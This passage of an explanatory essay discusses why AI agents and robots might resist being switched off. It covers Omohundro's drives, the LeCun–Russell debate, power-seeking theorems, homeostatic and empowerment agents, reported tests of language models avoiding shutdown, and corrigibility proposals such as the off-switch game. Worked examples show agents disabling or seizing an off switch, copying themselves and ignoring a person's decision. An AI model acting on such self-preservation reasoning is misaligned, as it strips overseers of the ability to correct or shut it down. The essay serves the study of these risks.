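The assistant had no goal of harming anyone. In one layout it stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another it left the bystander shut in a corner because moving the box would not have helped the user. The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment-maximising assistant may have had less reason to freeze the bystander because it already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

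Yang and colleagues calculated empowerment over only three steps, so it's unclear whether a measure that looked further ahead would protect bystanders. They also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The assistant also needs to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a place full of strangers.

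## Self-preservation and being switched off

An assistant that traps a bystander in a corner does limited harm if someone can turn it off. A robot with a drive to stay intact may have a reason to prevent someone from turning it off, but so may a robot designed without that drive. Survival is a *built-in* goal if a designer or natural selection has put it into the reward. *Instrumental self-preservation* is staying in operation because it serves some other goal.

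### The chess robot and the plug

The best-known argument for instrumental self-preservation comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he considers a powerful robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is off, so any action that lets someone turn it off has very low value by its own standard. Omohundro expected such a robot to resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines, take resources and guard its goal against changes. It would guard its goal because a later version with a different goal might play less chess.

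*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) calls these tendencies "drives", meaning subgoals that many kinds of system have and act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them". This differs from the sense in which a drive is a number that measures need. The argument doesn't mention a body, and requires only that the robot choose actions by their expected effect on its goal, that its model of the world include the switch, and that nothing else in its goal outweigh the lost games.

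The wording of a robot's goal affects whether it has a reason to avoid being switched off. A robot whose goal is to play good chess itself can't achieve it once someone turns it off, but if the goal is for good chess to be played by anyone, nothing is lost when a better robot takes its place.

### The view that machines lack a survival instinct

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that this fear rests on a false comparison with animals. They say natural intelligence evolved because it helped organisms survive and reproduce, so even simple animals have survival instincts. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they say that in these systems "intelligence and survival are decoupled" and intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

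This fits the evidence that a body alone doesn't produce a drive to survive. But it offers little reassurance about mortal robots, because their designers would add that drive on purpose or let simulated evolution produce it.

The article led to a public argument, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A nearby person has some chance, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said that under the best policy, the robot presses the button, although nobody gave it a survival instinct.

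Russell's conclusion also requires that pressing the button has no downside for the robot. Suppose pressing it delays the coffee by one step and γ = 0.9. The delay lowers the value of the coffee by 10%, so pressing gives a higher expected return only if the robot would otherwise have more than a 10% chance of being switched off on the way. Without discounting or any other downside, any nonzero chance of being switched off makes pressing the better choice.

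LeCun replied that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought that only very foolish people would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that designers could add new terms to the goal as problems appeared. Zador objected that attacking people is risky for a robot, and that it might do better to put an impenetrable shield around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

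The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the debate, thought the central question was whether people can close the gap between the goals they write and the goals they mean. In his view, LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not. Zador later co-wrote a research roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which includes the example of a paperclip-making AI that would be better off without people because they might switch it off.

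### How many goals favour staying on

Alexander Turner, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the participants should have asked how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, or how probable it is that an agent learns to seek power, given what people believe about its goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) answer the first of these questions mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

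In a simple example, a robot in a hall can enter either a cupboard, where it switches off for good, or a corridor that leads to three rooms. Once it enters a room, it stays there forever. A reward function gives every place a number, including the cupboard. If the robot maximises its average reward over an endless future, only the reward of the place where it ends up matters.

Any four different numbers can be assigned to the cupboard and the three rooms in 24 ways, and the cupboard gets the highest number in 6 of them. In the other 18, the robot does best to avoid being switched off. With 99 rooms, avoiding it is best in 99% of the assignments. The robot has no special aversion to the cupboard, which is just one of many final states.

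Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Two reward functions are permutations of each other if they use the same numbers but attach them to different states. If an agent maximises average reward and can end up in at least two states besides a given terminal state, then under most permutations of any reward function it does best to avoid that terminal state. In the video game *Pac-Man*, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, even if they have nothing to do with the game's score.

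They also define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest return available from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and the average is over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for being in $s$ at the start, which the agent can't control. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the cupboard has a POWER of 1/2 and the corridor has 3/4, which is the average value of the highest of three such numbers.

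Turner and colleagues prefer this measure to empowerment, which requires an arbitrary horizon and ignores how strongly the agent discounts future reward. In one of their examples, an agent's empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it never settles as the horizon grows.

The theorems have several conditions:

- They cover the best policies in environments with a finite number of states that the agent observes fully. Trained agents rarely find the best policy.
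- The result about shutdown assumes no discounting. With random rewards in the example, the chance that the cupboard is the best choice is 25% at γ = 1, about 28% at γ = 0.9 and 50% at γ = 0. Turner and colleagues' results for discounted rewards require symmetries that few environments have.
- "Most" counts every permutation equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random.
- The action that leads to more POWER isn't always the better one. In one example, an action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 instead of 2/3, but it is best for only a third of random reward functions.

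Turner and colleagues expect that an agent maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could, though they say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

If a robot's drive is known, that drive is better evidence of whether the robot would avoid being switched off than a count of how many reward functions favour staying on. The theorems allow the off state to have any reward, but a homeostatic agent's reward has a particular structure and may be among the minority that favour switching off.

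### What a built-in drive adds

Even if most goals already give an agent a reason to stay on, a built-in drive to survive removes some of the limits on that reason.

LeCun pointed out that a robot sent to fetch coffee has an instrumental reason to preserve itself only until the coffee arrives. A robot that is also rewarded for staying alive still has a reason to preserve itself afterward. It would also resist being replaced by something that could do the job better. An essay published by HumanProgress argues that properly designed AI need not seek survival because its goals are conditional and under outside control, but a built-in survival drive makes one of those goals unconditional.

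A reward for survival can also strengthen the robot's incentive to avoid being switched off. If the coffee is worth 1, the robot loses at most 1 when someone switches it off. An additional reward of 1 for every step alive would be worth 100 at γ = 0.99, so the robot would lose about a hundred times as much and would accept much larger penalties to protect itself.

LeCun also claimed in the debate that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much less strongly than built-in objectives. This is wrong for an agent that plans perfectly, because a unit of expected reward counts the same wherever it comes from. It is more plausible for an agent that learns. The coffee robot has to learn that being switched off would stop it from fetching coffee, and it may never do so if nobody used the switch in training. A survival reward, by contrast, gives it feedback at every step. If LeCun is right, the weakness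 of instrumental subgoals offers some protection against agents resisting being switched off, and a built-in survival drive removes part of that protection.

Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that some current language models sometimes act to avoid being shut down, though this varies with the model and the situation. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said of such models that "they want to survive like we do". Asked in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) whether the model Claude has a survival instinct, he pointed to intelligent agents' ability to create subgoals. That is an argument for instrumental self-preservation, which doesn't require an instinct. Resistance to shutdown alone isn't enough to tell whether a system has a survival instinct or is preserving itself for instrumental reasons, and the system might also be imitating behaviour described in its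 training data.

### Pausing, restoring and deleting

Whether a drive to survive makes an agent resist its off switch depends partly on whether shutdown counts as death. Christov-Moore and colleagues call a state terminal only if no outside reset rescues the agent from it, so a pause isn't death. But they also describe terminality as relative to the agent, whose capacity to act and recover has fallen to zero from its own perspective, though other people may repair its parts. A paused robot can't restart itself, so by this description a pause looks terminal while it lasts.

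The following cases assume a robot whose future rewards are worth 10 at γ = 0.9:

| Event | What remains | Effect on the robot's return |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for ten steps | Body, policy and memory | None if it counts only its own steps; falls to 3.5 if it counts time on the clock |
| Restart from yesterday's backup | Everything except what it learned since yesterday | Depends on whether the restored version's rewards count as its own |
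| Deletion with no copy | Perhaps the body | Falls to 0 |

Martin and colleagues define death as the end of an agent's percepts. Under this definition, a pause leaves no gap in the agent's history, because the next percept only arrives later. Restoring an agent from a day-old backup is harder to classify. The history that included the last day never continues, although the shorter history saved in the backup does. On a strict reading, the version that was running has died and a very similar one has taken its place.

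A paused robot may restart in a worse state, or not at all, because its battery can leak and its joints can corrode while its program is stopped. If the robot estimates a 30% chance that nobody will turn it on again, even a pause meant to be brief lowers its expected future reward by 30%. A drive to survive would then give it a reason to resist pauses as well as deletion, and a trustworthy promise to restart it would weaken that reason.

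### One switch, several drives

Applying the formulas for the different drives to the same off switch shows how much the choice of drive matters. The figures below are a derivation from those formulas and not the result of an experiment. They assume that:

- The agent discounts at γ = 0.9, plans perfectly and knows what the switch does.
- The switch stops it immediately and permanently, and no reward follows unless the table says otherwise.
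- It has no task and no concern for anyone else's needs.
- If it stays on, it faces no risk of death, has a drive of 1 at every later step and can always choose among five actions with different, predictable results.

| What the agent maximises | Staying on | Switching off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in drive, starting at the set point | −1 | 0 | Off |
| Fall in drive, starting at a drive of 3 | 2 | 0 | On |
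| Minus the current drive | −10 | 0 | Off |
| Time alive, if off counts as dead | 10 | 0 | On |
| Time alive, if off counts as alive | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Empowerment over one step | 2.32 bits | 0 bits | On |
| Path entropy of its actions | 16.1 | 0 | On, almost always |

An agent at its set point cannot reduce its drive any further. Its drive rises from 0 to 1 on the first step, giving a reward of −1, and then stays the same. Switching off avoids this loss, so the agent accepts shutdown and would even press the switch itself. A hungry agent that starts at a drive of 3 expects a reward of 2 from reducing its drive, so it prefers to stay on.

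By the identity for drive reduction, the return from staying on is the agent's present drive minus a weighted average of the drives it expects in future. The agent resists being switched off when its present drive is greater than this average and seeks shutdown when its present drive is smaller. Feeding such a robot lowers its present drive and so makes it easier to turn off. Multiplying the reward by a constant, as Yoshida and Man do, doesn't change the agent's choice.

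Giving the agent a task can reverse its preference for shutdown. If the agent also earns more than 0.1 per step for useful work while at its set point, the work is worth more than 1 in total and the agent does better by staying on. A homeostatic drive therefore makes shutdown attractive only while the robot has little else to gain, which is usually not the case because people build robots to do useful work.

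Recording the maximum drive at every death is the remedy for robots that would jump off cliffs, but it can also make robots resist being switched off when they would otherwise choose it. For example, if the maximum is 5, switching off at the set point gives −5, while staying on gives −1. The designer could exempt the off switch from this rule, but then the robot could easily avoid its future needs by switching itself off.

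The empowerment agent loses all its control when it switches off. It also has a reason to interfere with a switch that someone else controls. If a person has a 10% chance of using the switch on the next step, the agent's one-step empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 2.09. Disabling the switch brings it back to 2.32 bits. Taking control of the switch raises it to 2.58 bits, because the agent can then choose "off" as a sixth outcome.

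An agent that maximises its time alive could either seek or resist being switched off, depending on whether a switched-off robot counts as alive. Suppose that staying on carries a 10% risk of death per step, while a switched-off robot sits safely in a locked store. The robot has a 35% chance of surviving ten steps if it stays on. If it switches off, its chance is 100% when a stored robot counts as alive and 0% when it counts as dead.

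Whether an agent that minimises surprise gets a higher return by staying on depends on a similar choice about how the program treats being off. With an average surprise of 0.33 per step, staying on for ten steps gives a return of −3.3. Switching off gives 0 if no more observations follow, but −46 if the program counts each remaining step as an "off" state to which the agent's model assigns a probability of 1%.

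A trained agent might do none of these things. If it never encountered an off switch in training, it may treat the switch like any other object. Designers therefore can't predict from the reward alone how a robot will react to the switch, though they can use the reward to tell which reactions further learning would reinforce.

Seeking shutdown is also a fault, since a robot that turns itself off after every meal is useless. It might even misbehave to make people turn it off. Martin and colleagues nevertheless considered using this tendency as a safety device. If an agent's rewards are always negative, death is its best outcome, so it would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Unlike other "tripwires", this one doesn't need a rule that a clever agent might get round. They accept that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk, and that giving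 it a reasonably safe way to self-destruct would be difficult.

### Needs that can be satisfied

Some researchers think homeostatic goals are safer because an agent can have enough of something. Roland Pihlakas makes this case in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), and has also designed safety tests based on the idea with Joel Pyykkö. An AI that maximises paperclips always gains by making more. One with a target of 100 paperclips can stop at 100, and if it has several such targets, pushing one to an extreme moves it away from the others. The reward Pihlakas suggests is minus a weighted sum of squared deviations from the targets, which has the same form as a penalty for the current drive. An agent that has met all its targets can rest, and Pihlakas expects it to be easier to interrupt, because it has little to gain from carrying on and its designer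 can teach it to expect its targets to change.

The argument is convincing for a task with an end, like the 100 paperclips. It applies less well to a mortal body, whose needs are never met for long. Pihlakas notes that some needs, such as the human need for novelty, are limited at any one time but unlimited over time. The needs for food and battery charge are also of this kind. A robot that uses a unit of energy every hour needs only a little at a time, but it keeps needing more for as long as it runs.

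A limited need can also justify unlimited precautions, as Pihlakas acknowledges. Suppose a robot's set point is a full battery and a power cut would cause a drive of 100. The chance of a cut is 10%, and every spare battery halves it. The expected drive is 10 with no spares, 5 with one and 2.5 with two, and it never reaches zero. If adding each spare takes effort equivalent to a drive of 0.5, the robot stops at four spares. If it becomes capable enough to reduce that effort to 0.005, it stops at ten. If spares are also less effective, so that the chance of a cut is 10% divided by the total number of batteries, it stops at 44.

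In this example the robot stops because protection takes effort and has diminishing returns, which is also Pihlakas's answer to the problem. The set point limits how much charge the robot tries to keep in its battery, but not how much of the world it uses to guard that charge. An off switch is especially awkward because, if the robot counts being off as a large deviation, disabling the switch may be the easiest precaution.

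A commenter on the post raised another objection. An AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and slightly dislikes all effort won't build a fortress around the bin, but it might copy its program without that dislike and let the copy build the fortress. Pihlakas replied that making the copy takes effort, that the original agent would be responsible for the copy's actions, and that a well-made agent would have several goals that the fortress might harm. Another commenter supported the design for agents of roughly human ability that can't make many copies of themselves.

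Changing a set point raises a separate problem. If the robot judges the future by its present target of an 80% charge, it has a reason to resist a change to 20%. If it judges the future by whatever target it will have then, it has a reason to seek a target that is easier to meet. Pihlakas wants agents to do neither, and says the details still need to be worked out and tested.

### Does a stake in the world help?

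Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a motive to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". They reply that an agent that can reshape the world but has no stake in it may be more dangerous. They also think vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share some priorities with people.

The reply compares two kinds of agent but doesn't show that adding a survival drive makes a given agent safer. An agent with no stake in the world can still have instrumental reasons to resist shutdown, and giving it a body to protect doesn't remove those reasons and may add to them. A robot could also have a stake in the world without having one in people, whom it may be able to replace.

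Christov-Moore and colleagues make a more specific argument about irreversible actions. An agent that has learned how dangerous such actions are should become cautious about drastic decisions, including gambles with a high reward. This could prevent some disasters. But they describe entering a terminal state as "infinite irreversibility", so if the agent regards shutdown as terminal, the same caution would lead it to avoid shutdown above almost everything else. People would need the agent to care more about outcomes that are irreversible for them than about those that are irreversible for itself.

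The computer scientist Robert Fisher takes a more moderate position in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, arguing that self-preservation in AI need not endanger people if engineers design it properly. This is easy to accept for ordinary hazards, since a robot that avoids stairs and recharges on time is safer and more useful than one that doesn't. It is harder to design a robot that protects itself from these hazards but doesn't resist when its operators try to switch it off.

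### Designing for correction

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term *corrigibility* for an agent's willingness to let its makers correct it or shut it down, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. One method they examined gives the agent, on shutdown, exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. In the off-switch comparison, an agent that maximises the fall in its drive would receive −1 for shutdown at the set point and 2 at a drive of 3, so it would have no reason to prevent or cause the shutdown.

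Making an agent indifferent to being switched off requires a compensating reward that is correct in every state, and an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the switch working. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements, one of which was that the agent pass on the shutdown behaviour to any new agents it builds.

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues described the *off-switch game*, in which a robot is unsure what a person wants and the person can switch it off. Suppose the robot's planned action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −1 to the person, and only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 1 on average, because the person allows the action only if it is worth 2. A robot that cares only about the person's interests therefore has a reason to leave the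 switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot is certain what the person wants, and weakens if the person makes mistakes.

A built-in survival drive can undo this result. Suppose the robot also gives its own continued operation a value of $s$. Waiting is then worth $0.5(2+s)$, because the person switches it off half the time, and acting at once is worth $0.5+s$. The robot ignores the person whenever $s$ is greater than 1. At $s = 1.5$, acting gives 2 and waiting gives 1.75. The robot still has the goal of helping and still rates the person as better informed, but the expected loss from being switched off outweighs the benefit of asking.

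The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time, but that still prefer to do better among possible futures of the same length. Such an agent would work well for as long as it ran but wouldn't give anything up to make its run longer or shorter. A reward for every step alive is incompatible with this, because it makes a longer run better by definition. A homeostatic drive could be compatible if training compared only lives of equal length. The agent would then prefer a hundred steps well fed to a hundred steps hungry, but wouldn't have a preference about running for more than a hundred.
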